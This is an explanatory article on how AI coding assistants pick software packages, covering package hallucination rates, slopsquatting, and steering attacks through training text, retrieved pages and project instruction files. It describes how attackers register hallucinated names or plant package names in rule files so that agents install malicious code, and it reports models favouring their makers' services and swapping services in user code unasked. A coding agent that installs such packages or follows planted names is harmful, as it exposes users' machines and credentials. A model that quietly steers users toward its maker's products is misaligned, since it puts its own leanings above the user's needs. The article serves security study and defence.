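# How AI assistants choose software packages, and whether attackers can steer the choice

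## How a package name gets from a model to a computer

A package, also called a library, is a bundle of reusable code that programmers install for jobs many programs share, such as reading spreadsheets or drawing charts. Python programmers install most of their packages from PyPI, and JavaScript programmers install most of theirs from npm. Both are registries, public collections from which anyone can install a package by typing its name. A package that a project relies on is called a dependency of that project. Packages have dependencies of their own, so one install command can bring in many packages that the programmer never chose.

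AI assistants, the products built on language models that answer coding questions or write code, now choose some of the packages that programs use. An assistant that writes a program has to name the packages the program needs, and each name determines whose code gets installed on the user's computer. Attackers therefore have a reason to care which names the assistant gives. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues point out in *Package Hallucinations* (2025) that PyPI and npm, which hold millions of packages, accept anonymous uploads without rigorous oversight. Whoever registers an unused name controls what people get when they install the package with that name.

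### Why installing a package can run its author's code

Python's standard installer, pip, receives some packages as source distributions, which it has to build on the user's machine before installing them. *Build System Interface*, in pip's official documentation, explains that pip creates a temporary environment, installs the build tools the package requires, and runs a "build backend", a program the package declares. The package's author therefore decides what code runs during the build, before the user has used any of the package. The temporary environment separates the build tools from the user's other packages, but not from the user's files. *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code*, in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, says that build code can read a user's login keys as easily as any other program can.

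Many Python packages also come as ready-built archives called wheels, which pip unpacks without running anything from them. The package's code runs later, when a program imports it. A package can also install a startup file that Python runs every time it starts. In March 2026, a malicious release of litellm used such a file to send cloud credentials to an attacker, including from machines that had installed litellm only as a dependency of something else. A malicious release of lightning the next month ran its code on import. Both packages were well established and no model had invented their names, but the owner of any package can run code in the same ways.

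JavaScript packages on npm can carry scripts that run before, during and after installation. `npm install` used to run these scripts automatically, so installing a malicious package was enough to run an attacker's script. Since version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, npm skips dependencies' scripts unless the project has explicitly allowed them. A package's ordinary code still runs once a program loads it. Developers can allow scripts with another command, which, according to npm's documentation, can approve every package awaiting approval at once. A coding agent, an AI assistant that can also run commands, edit project files and install packages, could issue that command too.

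### One request and three sources of a name

Suppose a user asks an assistant to extract tables from a PDF in Python. Two suitable packages are `tabula-py` and `camelot-py`. Programs import them as `tabula` and `camelot`, but on PyPI those shorter names belong to different packages. An assistant can therefore write a correct program but give the wrong install command by leaving out `-py`. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up `tabula` on 2 September 2026 and found a formatter for text tables, last released in November 2012, that has no connection with PDFs.

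The assistant may know a name from training. A language model learns from a large body of text, including code and tutorials, and writes by predicting what is likely to come next, so it is likely to repeat names that often appeared near PDF code in that text. The model does not check PyPI as it writes, so the name may be good, outdated, or missing from every registry. A name that is missing from every registry is called a package hallucination. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026) reports that, according to researchers at Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, models also tend to bring in old components that were frequent in their training data instead of the latest versions.

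Import names add to the confusion because they can differ from the names used to install packages. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, gave 300 coding requests to a small open model, with a larger one as a fallback, and ran the package names in the answers through an automatic checker. It flagged `tabula` four times and `camelot` once as suspicious lookalikes. Some of those flags may be false alarms, because the checker collected names from import statements as well as install commands, and `import tabula` is the correct import for `tabula-py`. Problems can arise later, when the program stops because a module is missing and somebody installs whatever the assistant suggests. Park describes such a case in *Slopsquatting*. OpenAI's Deep Research wrote him a small web application that failed with an error, and to fix it the assistant recommended a package that was not on PyPI.

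Publicity such as a press release could reach a model through training if it was online when the developer collected the training text. A press release published later could only reach a later model. Training text may also contain pages that quoted a package's download count on some past day, but the model isn't connected to the counter itself, so inflating the count today doesn't change any existing model. It could affect a later model slowly and indirectly, if the high count attracts users who write code and tutorials that the later model learns from.

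The second source is retrieval, which means fetching web pages, documentation or registry data and giving them to the model before it answers. Park observed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searching the web mid-task. He also gave Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, tools for looking up documentation and searching the web. Cursor then invented fewer names than the other agents, but it still made mistakes, some of which came from the retrieved text. It picked up terms from search snippets and from the introductory README files of projects in other languages, and reused a JavaScript name as if it belonged to a Python package.

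For the PDF request, a search might return a tutorial that uses `tabula-py`, the registry page of the unrelated `tabula`, and a company's announcement of a new PDF tool, all of which reach the model as text. This is the most direct route for a press release, if the search engine returns it for a question about PDF tables and the tool passes on its contents. Popularity signals, which are public numbers that people take as a sign of quality, such as download counts and GitHub stars, can also reach the model if a fetched page shows them or the agent requests them from a statistics service. Many registry lookups return none of this. A bare existence check shows only whether somebody has taken the name, so the unrelated `tabula` would pass.

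Instruction files are the third source. Developers add these files to a project to tell a coding agent how to work there, typically under names such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex. *Agent READMEs* (2025) compares them to a lasting memory that saves the developer from repeating the same rules in every session. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025), a study of such files for Claude Code, found that they most often contain instructions for building and running the project. The names of packages to install would probably appear in those instructions. If the file in our example lists `camelot-py` for PDF work, the agent has a package name before it searches for anything.

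Agents differ in how they load these files. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Mistral Vibe puts the project's main file into the model's prompt and adds files from subfolders when the agent reads something there. OpenCode also accepts instruction files from a web address, so the text can be stored outside the project. Hermes scans each file for signs of planted instructions and blocks the whole file if it finds any. Skills, which are instruction files that an agent reuses across many tasks, can carry package names in the same way.

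A press release or download count gets into an instruction file only if a person, or an agent with permission to edit the file, puts it there. But a rule in the file can lead the agent to such information indirectly. For example, an agent told to choose the most downloaded package that fits has to look up the download counts.

In practice the three sources mix, and the answer seldom shows which one supplied the name. `tabula-py` looks the same whether it came from the model's training, a tutorial or a project file. Showing that a web page changed an assistant's choice therefore requires comparing answers with and without the page.

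### Who runs the install command

A chat assistant writes an install command, and the user decides whether to copy it into a terminal. Spracklen and colleagues regard an invented package name inside such a command as the most dangerous form of the mistake, since a user who follows the advice will download whatever has been published under that name. Users can look at the package's page first, but it is unclear how many do, and the same researchers worry about "vibe coding", the practice of building software from a model's suggestions without reviewing them closely.

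A coding agent can remove that pause by running the install command itself. In automatic mode, the command-line version of Codex can issue `pip install` commands, and Park notes that it may download and execute a malicious package without detecting it. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a series of attack tests on coding agents, counts an attack as successful once the agent runs the install command for the attacker's package. The package's popularity and publicity no longer matter at that stage, because the installer works from the name and version it receives.

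Agents do not often add dependencies to projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that 1.3% of pull requests (sets of changes proposed to a project) written by agents added a new package. For Python the share was 2.8%. The 2,128 additions included 1,119 different libraries. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes by agents and humans, including updates and removals, and found that agents chose versions with an already known vulnerability 2.46% of the time.

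Pull requests probably understate how often agents try to install packages, because they record only what ends up in the project, and an agent may install a package just to test it. Schipper searched the records of his own agents for August 2026 and found 121 install commands in 135 sessions, naming 34 different packages. These figures come from one developer's laptop and are not comparable with a share of pull requests, but they suggest that agents routinely propose installs.

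### Typosquatting, dependency confusion and slopsquatting

Attackers exploited package names long before language models wrote code. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name similar to a popular package's name and waits for people to type it by mistake. In dependency confusion, the attacker registers the name of a company's internal package on a public registry, so that the company's tools may fetch the public version instead of the internal one.

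Slopsquatting means registering a package name that models hallucinate, so that anyone who follows the model's suggestion installs the registrant's code. The usual defence against typosquatting, such as npm's refusal of new names that are too similar to existing ones, does little here. An invented name often looks like an ordinary small library, as Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* observes.

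The term comes from Seth Larson, the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, and dates from April 2025. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket on 8 April, credited Larson with coining it and Andrew Nesbitt, who runs the package database Ecosyste.ms, with spreading it. Nesbitt also names Larson as the source in his definition, which Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog on 12 April. Some later accounts get this wrong. 張 attributes the word to Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who registered a hallucinated npm name in January 2026, nine months after the word appeared in print. Raj and Sahu attribute it to Spracklen's group, which described the attack in 2024, before it had this name.

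### Two different attacks

Discussions of AI and package security often conflate two attacks that need different evidence. In the first, the attacker registers a package name that the model already suggests, and does nothing to the model except ask it questions. In the sequence Spracklen and colleagues describe, the attacker asks for code, notices that the answer includes a package that does not exist, and publishes malicious code under that name. Later, another user asks something similar, receives the same name and installs the package. The attacker doesn't need to publicize the package because the model recommends it. The attack works only if the model gives other users the same invented name, so the risk depends on how often models invent names and how consistently they repeat them.

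In the other attack, called steering, the attacker already controls a package and changes what a model reads or learns so that the model names it. The attacker could do this through training text, retrieved pages or instruction files. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes steering despite its title, because an instruction file supplies the name and the model does not have to invent it. Whether press releases or download counts can influence a model's choice is also a question about steering, and a high hallucination rate is not evidence that either can.

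An attacker can combine the two methods by registering an invented name and then adding a convincing README, documentation and a GitHub repository, as Spracklen and colleagues warn. An assistant that searches the web may then find this material. Reports of attacks don't always separate the two methods either. 張 treats Eriksen's registration of an invented name as part of the same trend as PromptMink, a campaign whose operators reportedly wrote documentation for packages to get models to recommend them.

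A controlled test can show that a particular change to a model's input or training alters the package names it suggests, but only for the models and requests tested. Field observations, such as download records for a newly registered name, can show that real computers fetched a package, but rarely why. An incident report can show that an attacker tried a method, and sometimes whom it harmed, but not how often the method succeeds.

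## Tests of which real packages models prefer

An attacker who wants a model to name a new package has to displace whatever the model would otherwise name. Researchers have measured what models choose without an attacker by giving them tasks that mention no package and counting the packages in their answers. These tests show how often models name the same few packages, and which tasks are exceptions.

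### A few familiar libraries

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-Coder. The researchers took their tasks from BigCodeBench, a public collection of Python exercises with reference solutions, and kept the 525 whose descriptions did not reveal any library used in the solution. They told each model to use at least one external library and had it answer every task three times.

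All eight models relied most on NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data, and Matplotlib for charts. No model used more than 39 different libraries across the whole set of exercises. Twist and colleagues see this as a lack of diversity, since more than 7,000 Python libraries had passed 100,000 downloads in July 2025. But the reference solutions used only 34 libraries in total, so the exercises partly explain the low numbers.

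The figures for NumPy are better evidence of overuse. For 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use NumPy, at least one model imported it. Depending on the model, these made up 35% to 45% of the tasks for which it imported NumPy, and some needed only simple arithmetic. A reference solution is just one way to do a task, so a different solution isn't necessarily worse. The instruction to use an external library could also have inflated the numbers, so the researchers repeated the test on two models with other instructions. Making the library optional, or leaving the instruction out, hardly changed the results. Telling the models to use only Python's standard library, the modules that come with the language, reduced their use of outside packages, but the ones they still used came from the same small group.

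The models' choices were even more uniform when they started a project from scratch. Twist and colleagues asked each model 100 times for the initial code for five kinds of project. For a database project, every model used SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its answers. For a web scraper, a program that collects data from websites, every answer from every model imported both BeautifulSoup and Requests.

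The researchers then compared four favourites with alternatives that were gaining GitHub stars faster. For tables and charts, a library's share is the proportion of tasks for which at least one of the eight models used it.

| Job | Favourite (first release) | Share | Faster-growing alternative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of data | pandas (2010) | 58% of tasks | Polars (2020) | none |
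| Charts | Matplotlib (2011) | 57% of tasks | Plotly (2013) | one task |
| Web server | Flask (2010) | 88% of answers | FastAPI (2018) | 9% of answers |
| Distributed computing | Dask (2015) | 52% of answers | Ray (2016) | 16% of answers |

These averages combine models with different preferences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI in 48% of its web server answers and Flask in 39%, while five of the eight models used Flask every time. The open models' answers varied least, perhaps because their default temperature, which controls how random the answers are, is lower.

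### Recommendations and code do not always match

Twist and colleagues also tested whether models use the libraries they recommend. They asked each model to rank the best libraries for each of the five projects, then compared that ranking with how often the model had used each library. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. Agreement was statistically significant in only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and project, with values from 0.41 to 0.73.

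That result exaggerates the gap for libraries. All eight models ranked SQLAlchemy first for the database project and almost always used it, yet none of those combinations counts as a significant match. The models used so few other database libraries that there was hardly any order to compare.

The gap is much clearer for programming languages, which the researchers tested with five projects poorly suited to Python. A model's top recommendation was also the language it used most in only 7 of 40 combinations. For a web server handling many simultaneous requests, GPT-4o-mini's average ranking put Go first and Python eighth. When writing the code, the model used JavaScript in 73% of answers, Python in 28% and Go in 2%.

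A test of steering therefore has to look at the code or the install command. An attacker might get a package into a model's list of recommendations but not into the programs the model writes. The model might also use a package in its code without recommending it, in which case a developer who asked it for recommendations might notice nothing wrong.

### Models and their makers' products

Some preferences have little to do with how popular a product is. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own maker's services. Its benchmark, VIBench, has 20 Python scenarios, such as storing files, translating text or passing messages between programs, for which several large companies offer a suitable service. These are mostly cloud services, but programs usually connect to them through packages that the providers publish, so choosing a service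 often means choosing a package too.

The researchers compared ten models from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba with three from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, whose makers have no known ties to the services in the benchmark. They counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's own because the two companies are partners. To measure a model's bias in each scenario, they took the share of its answers that used its maker's service and subtracted the three comparison models' share for the same service. If a Google model chose Google in 60% of its answers and the comparison models did so in 45%, its bias would be 15 percentage points. Without the subtraction, a model would seem to favour its maker even when other models chose the same service just as often. In one messaging scenario, for example, all the models used Google's service except Amazon's, which used Amazon's own service.

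Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias towards their maker when they answered single requests. The bias was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 18.8 points, followed by Amazon's Nova Pro at 12.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini at 7.9. Their biases rose to 39.2, 30.8 and 18.2 points when they worked as coding agents building ten-file projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google less often than the comparison models did in single answers, but 16.3 points more often as an agent.

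In the agent tests, listing documented options from several providers in the prompt did not reliably reduce bias. It cut Nova Pro's bias from 51.0 points to 10.6, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 13.1 to 19.6.

An agent's first choice also tended to carry over into the rest of the project. Each project included four files for jobs that did not depend on the service in the first file, so the agent was free to choose again. When Gemini 2.5 Flash started with a Google service, Google accounted for 90.3% of its choices in those four files. Qwen 3.6 Plus started with an Alibaba service in only 4.5% of runs, but in those runs Alibaba accounted for 77.8% of the later choices. These figures cover only runs that began with the model maker's own service, so they could reflect a general habit of staying with the first provider, which a developer might also do for convenience. VIBench does not test whether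 agents treat ordinary packages this way. If they do, an attacker would gain most by influencing the first choice in a project.

Given the comparison models' results, general popularity is unlikely to explain the whole bias, but the cause is unknown. A company may train its models on more of its own documentation and code. Catal and colleagues did not test causes, and they warn against reading the results as evidence of intent. They also cite *The Invisible Hand* (2025), in which Zhang and colleagues found that models favour certain cloud providers and sometimes replace a service in a user's existing code without being asked.

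### What Claude Code picks for new projects

The tests by Twist and colleagues used older models that only wrote code. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested a coding agent on four newly started projects: a web application, a Python data service, an invoicing site and a command-line tool. Using three Claude models, they sent Claude Code 2,430 open requests, such as "add user authentication", covering 20 kinds of tool. Claude Code then read its own answers and extracted a main choice from 2,073 of them. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that having Claude Code read its own answers could introduce a systematic bias.

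In some categories, Claude Code nearly always chose the same tool. It chose pytest in every answer about testing the Python project, and the payment service Stripe in 91% of answers about payments. The most common result overall, in 12% of cases, was that Claude Code wrote the feature itself instead of using an outside tool.

Some well-known packages were rarely or never Claude Code's main choice. Redux, a JavaScript package for keeping track of an application's state, was never the main choice in its category, where a package called Zustand was the main choice in 65% of answers. Claude Code could clearly name Redux, since it mentioned the package 23 times and offered it twice as an alternative. The email service SendGrid was an alternative 55 times and the main choice only 7 times. The web framework Express was also never the main choice, but this is weaker evidence because most of the test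 projects already had a framework.

Models from the same company also differed. For connecting the web application to its database, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma in 79% of answers and the newer Drizzle in 21%, while Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time. For background jobs in Python, Sonnet 4.5 always chose the long-established Celery, and Opus 4.6 never did. Each share is based on at most 15 answers, from five wordings each run three times, but Prisma's drop from 79% to zero and Celery's from 100% to zero are unlikely to be due to chance.

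This movement towards newer libraries seems to contradict the preference for old ones that Twist and colleagues found. Ong and Vikati suggest that it happens because later models learn from more recent text. But *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026 by Amplifying, the firm behind the first study, lists the same training cutoff, August 2025, for all three models. If that date is right, newer training data cannot explain why Opus 4.6 dropped Prisma. The cause might instead be the mix of data, or the later stages of training that shape how a model answers.

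The July study repeated the requests with two more recent models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Both wrote their own code more often, in 21.4% and 20.5% of cases. The change was largest for caching (keeping recent results in memory for reuse). Sonnet 4.5 had never written its own cache, but Fable 5 did so in 57% of its answers, each time adding a note that named Redis, the established caching tool, as a later replacement. When an agent writes a feature itself, there is no new package for an attacker to supply, although a developer who follows the note may install one later.

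Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 share a cutoff of January 2026. On 248 identical requests, they agreed 95% of the time about whether to use an outside tool, but only 80% of the time about which one. Amplifying infers that the models' choice of brand is not yet settled, and that vendors can get chosen by improving their documentation and making setup easier. Amplifying did not check this by changing any vendor's documentation, and it sells studies of this kind to vendors.

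Pull requests from working projects show a wider variety of packages than either set of tests. In the study of agents' pull requests described earlier, agents added more than a thousand different libraries. Real projects have more specialised needs than exercises do. Many also contain the most popular packages already, and the researchers counted only new additions, so an agent that used pandas in a project that already had it was not counted. Neither pull requests nor test answers show which other packages the agent considered.

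### What a good choice involves

A count of picks doesn't show whether the picks were sensible. Singla and colleagues have proposed a benchmark for judging that, called DepDec-Bench. They have not built it yet, but their design sets out what an agent should get right:

- whether the job needs an outside package, or whether the standard library or the project's own code is enough;
- whether the project already has a suitable dependency that the agent can reuse;
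- which package to add when the project lacks what the job requires, and whether the organisation's rules permit it;
- which version to install, so that the agent avoids releases with known vulnerabilities.

Each task would run once with the rules in the prompt and once without, to distinguish following instructions from making a sound decision unprompted. In one example, a project has trouble reading dates and already contains a library that can read them. The agent passes if it uses that library and fails if it adds another or writes its own code. In another example, the agent must check a cryptographic signature. It should add an approved cryptography library, and writing its own cryptography code counts as unsafe.

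The two examples show why a general rule to avoid dependencies would not be enough. Claude Code with Fable 5 wrote its own login and authentication code in 64% of the relevant answers. Amplifying is relaxed about homemade caches, but even it says authentication deserves a second look.

The list leaves out popularity, which can be a rough guide because people tend to maintain and document widely used packages better, but which doesn't show whether a project needs the package. A check for known vulnerabilities would miss a malicious package that appeared yesterday, because nobody would have reported it yet. The organisation's own rules are more likely than the other requirements on the list to keep such a package out, if they limit agents to approved packages or trusted publishers.

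### An attempt to weaken the preference

Di Sipio, Di Rocco and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Popularity Bias in Third-Party Library Recommendations Using LLMs*, tried to make small Llama models recommend less obvious libraries for Java projects. Their prompts described a project and told the model to avoid popular libraries. They counted a recommendation as correct if the project used that library, and also measured what share of the available libraries the model recommended across all projects.

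With the simplest set-up and the smallest Llama 2 model, only 12% of recommendations were correct, and the recommendations covered 26% of the catalogue. Llama 3, with some example projects in the prompt, got 47% right and covered 58%. A penalty meant to push heavily used libraries down the list raised the share of correct recommendations to 67% but made the results less diverse. Coverage fell to 40%, and a score for finding relevant but less popular libraries fell from 40% to 10%. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, raised that score to 60% and coverage to 55%, but the share of correct recommendations fell to 45%.

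No set-up found more than a fifth of the libraries that the projects used, and Di Sipio and colleagues conclude that these models could not solve the problem. Their scoring is stricter than it needs to be, because it counts a suitable library as wrong if the project used a different one. Still, simply instructing the models to avoid popular libraries was not enough.

Usage figures affected the recommendations in this experiment only because the researchers had built them into the penalty. The Llama models never looked the figures up. If someone had inflated a library's figures, the penalty should have pushed that library further down.

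### Popularity and popularity signals

Models tend to repeat names that were frequent in their training text, so a model can favour NumPy without ever having seen a download count. A model that read download counts and chose the highest would also pick NumPy, so the choice alone isn't enough to tell which is happening. Telling them apart requires an experiment that changes only the displayed count, which none of the preference studies did.

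The tests by Twist and colleagues show that models name familiar libraries even when the prompt contains no popularity signal. The prompts contained a task and a short instruction, with no download counts or stars. The results for Claude Code are harder to interpret because a coding agent may search the web while it works, and Ong and Vikati's counts don't separate answers that followed a search from answers that did not.

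Some of the choices also fit poorly with the idea that models choose packages by their popularity figures. Ray and Celery both had more GitHub stars than Dask and were gaining them faster, yet the models in Twist and colleagues' tests used Dask far more. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the star counts date from December 2024, after training had ended for all eight models. But such a lag would be expected if the models had learned from older text and had no access to current counts. Amplifying also reports, from a comparison of Kimi, GLM and Claude models, that the same questions produced different choices in English and in Chinese, although a package's download count is the same in either language.

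Training text could plausibly explain these preferences, but these studies have not proved that it does. Popular packages may be better, and a model trained to write working code could learn to use them for that reason. Ong and Vikati say they cannot separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in the training data. Gu and colleagues (2025), cited by Catal and colleagues, argue that models overlook less popular libraries even when these do the same job, which would suggest that quality is not the full explanation.

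Frequency in public code doesn't seem to be the full explanation either. Twist and colleagues found that the models used Python for 90% to 97% of language-neutral exercises, far more than they would expect from an even sample of the code on GitHub. They suspect that model developers favour Python when assembling the training data or during later training. Developers may favour particular packages too. If so, an attacker could not tell from public code alone how much new text would change a model's choice. Researchers could test the effect of frequency directly by training otherwise identical models on texts that mention a package more or less often.

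### Where a new package has the best chance

Models' preference for established packages gives some protection against a new malicious one. In a Python database project, the attacker would have to displace SQLAlchemy, which the models in Twist and colleagues' tests named almost every time. A model that has never encountered the new package will hardly ever suggest it unprompted. If the model searches the web, the attacker's page competes with years of tutorials, questions and documentation about SQLAlchemy, and with what the model learned in training.

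The amount of competing text probably matters most. If 10,000 pages recommend an established package for a task, 50 new pages about another package make up about 0.5% of the total. If only 20 pages discuss the task, the same 50 pages make up 71%. Models do not choose packages in proportion to page counts, so these percentages don't predict how often an attack would work. But they show why the same effort could have much more effect when the task involves an obscure file format or a little-used device than when it involves data tables.

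Ong and Vikati found that the strength of a model's preference varies a lot between tasks. When they repeated a request three times with the same model and project, all three answers agreed in 93% of cases for automated build and test systems, but in only 40% for real-time features such as live updates. Opus 4.6 spread its choices for real-time features across 14 tools. When no option has a clear lead, a small influence could decide the answer.

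But a task with no clear favourite isn't necessarily open to an unknown package. For real-time features, the choices included several established tools and a lot of custom code. When a request was ambiguous, Claude Code sometimes asked a question instead of choosing. These tests also leave out the most obscure tasks, which have few packages and little written about them, because all 20 of Ong and Vikati's categories are common needs in software development. The idea that niche tasks are more exposed is therefore an inference from how models learn and search, and none of these studies has tested it.

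Fewer developers ask about niche tasks, so attackers would also reach fewer people through them, although a specialised package could suit an attacker targeting one industry or company. For common tasks, an attacker may do better to take over a package that models already recommend, as in the malicious releases of litellm and lightning. The models' preference for established names then offers no protection and may send more users to the compromised package.

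## How often models invent package names

Slopsquatting depends on models naming packages that do not exist. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking models for large amounts of code and checking whether the packages named in the answers exist.

Studies report hallucination rates in two ways. The mention-level rate is the share of package names that are invented, and the generation-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one invented name. Suppose a model gives ten answers with four package names each, and 8 of the 40 names are invented. The mention-level rate is 20%. The generation-level rate is 20% if two answers contain all eight invented names, but 80% if eight answers contain one each.

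### From a prompt to a rate

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) carried out the largest of these studies, *We Have a Package for You!*, and several later ones build on their method. They took half of their prompts from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. For the other half, they had a language model, Llama 2, turn the descriptions of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm into requests for code, so a suitable package existed for each of these requests.

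Next, each of the 16 models wrote code for 19,200 Python prompts, and the 14 that did not specialise in Python also wrote code for 19,200 JavaScript prompts, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

Finding the package names in those samples is the hardest step, because import names and package names can differ. Spracklen and colleagues collected names from any install commands rather than rely on import statements. They then gave each code sample back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages the code needed. They also asked the model which packages would help with the original request. Based on the paper's totals, install commands supplied about 3% of the names. The rest came from asking the models, much as a user might ask what to install after a program fails.

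Finally, the researchers checked each name against lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024, and counted it as hallucinated if it was missing. The check would not catch an invented name that an attacker had already registered, so the true rates could be higher.

### Results for the models of 2024

The models gave about 2.23 million package names, counting repeats, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) did not exist. There were 205,474 different invented names. Invented names averaged 5.2% of mentions for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the open models were small, so the gap may have more to do with size than with openness.

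The names in install commands matter most because a user can run those commands directly. Adding up the paper's figures shows that about 13% of these names were invented, compared with 19.7% of all names.

GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate of any model. Later reports usually give it as 3.59%, but according to the paper's detailed results, that figure covers only Python. Its JavaScript rate was 4.00%, and its combined rate is about 3.8%. CodeLlama 7B had the highest rates, 26.1% for Python and 35.7% for JavaScript. Every model tested in both languages had a higher rate in JavaScript.

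Security researcher Bar Lanyado had earlier measured much higher rates for two of the same models, 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4. Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.8% and 4.1% in Python. The large gap suggests that the prompts and counting rules can affect the rate as much as the choice of model does.

Temperature also affected how often models invented package names. Raising it from 0 to 1 had little effect on OpenAI's models, but at the maximum of 2, GPT-3.5's rate reached 31.8%. At their highest temperatures, the open models gave more invented names than real ones. Models also invented more names when prompts dealt with questions or packages that had become popular in the past year. Models that named a wider range of packages tended to have higher rates.

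Few of the invented names look like spelling mistakes. Of 76,489 invented Python names, 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name, while almost half differed from every real name by at least six characters. Another 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages, which the models had recommended for Python. Only 133 were the names of packages since removed from PyPI, so outdated training text explains very little. Three of the four models that the researchers examined more closely could tell real names from invented ones more than 75% of the time when asked directly, so they had some of the knowledge they needed to avoid the mistake.

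### Whether the same name comes back

Invented package names are useful to attackers mainly when models repeat them. To measure repetition, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led a model to invent a package and repeated each one ten times. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and between one and nine times in the remaining 18%. The names that never came back give users little protection, because an attacker can run the same test and register only the names that do.

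The 43% applies to prompts that had already produced an invented name, not to coding requests in general. The test covered four models and only Python. It repeated each prompt word for word, but other users would phrase the same request differently, which might lead the model to a different name. The main experiment asked for package lists at a temperature of 0.01, which leaves almost no randomness in the output. If the researchers kept that setting for the repetitions, an assistant running at a normal temperature would probably repeat the same invented names less often.

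Of the distinct package names that the 16 models invented, 81% were each unique to one model, even though the models included several versions of GPT, CodeLlama and DeepSeek. An attacker would therefore usually have had to choose names aimed at one model's users.

### Counting answers instead of names

The mention-level rates are shares of package names, but some reports treat them as shares of answers. Gooding, for example, wrote that the two worst models, CodeLlama 7B and CodeLlama 34B, hallucinated "in over a third of outputs". Their mention-level rates exceed a third only for JavaScript. The models in the study gave almost four package names per code sample on average, so the share of samples with at least one invented name, which the paper doesn't report, could be quite different.

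*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust and measured the share of answers that contained an invented package name. The share ranged from 0.22% to 46.15%. These figures can't be compared with the rates of 5.2% and 21.7%, which are shares of package mentions.

Their prompt set was also much smaller. It combined seven phrasings with 13 tasks, and each model answered every combination five times, giving 455 answers per language. The lowest rate, 0.22%, therefore represents a single answer. Some tasks were obscure, such as configuring an old network card or drawing on a 1970s computer. Others asked about things that do not exist in order to induce hallucinations, and models invented packages almost twice as often when answering these. The rates for everyday programming requests may well be lower.

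Larger models invented packages less often on average, but models of the same size also differed widely. Three were versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Meta's own version invented Python packages in 25.9% of answers, Nvidia's in 4.8% and Abacus.AI's in 2.4%. All three started from the same base model, so the further training that each company gave its version probably accounts for most of the difference.

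### Five models from 2025 and 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave Spracklen's prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Each model answered every prompt once in late April 2026, for a total of 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in the earlier versions. The old range of 4.62% to 6.10% still circulates, for instance in the programme of a conference that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) held a month before the correction.

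In the corrected results, the models hallucinated between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names. The last column below gives the generation-level rate recalculated without the answers that Churilov counts as refusals.

| Model | Mention-level rate | Generation-level rate | Refusals | Generation-level rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
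| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest mention-level rate (the share of package names that are invented) and the lowest generation-level rate (the share of answers with at least one invented name). About 5% of the package names it gave did not exist (982 of roughly 19,600), and these appeared in 2.15% of its answers (about 860 of 39,969). But some 12,600 of those answers were refusals that named no packages. Excluding them raises the generation-level rate to 3.1%, which puts GPT-5.4-mini third among the five models.

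Calling these answers refusals is a little misleading, because Churilov's count includes empty answers and the reply "None". Spracklen's original instructions told models to reply "None" when a question needed no code. If Churilov kept those instructions, some of the "refusals" were correct answers. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with the least possible reasoning to save money, and it might behave differently at its usual setting.

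The ranking depends on small differences. The mention-level rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini are too close to separate statistically, as are the generation-level rates of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku did better on both measures than Sonnet, the larger model from the same company. Churilov first attributed this partly to extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering, but withdrew the explanation after finding that neither model had used it.

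### What the correction removed

The largest group of errors in Churilov's earlier versions came from import names. For example, `import tabula` is the correct way to load the package `tabula-py`. If PyPI had no package called `tabula`, a checker that looked up import names would count that correct line as a hallucination. The earlier versions made this mistake between 144 and 207 times per model.

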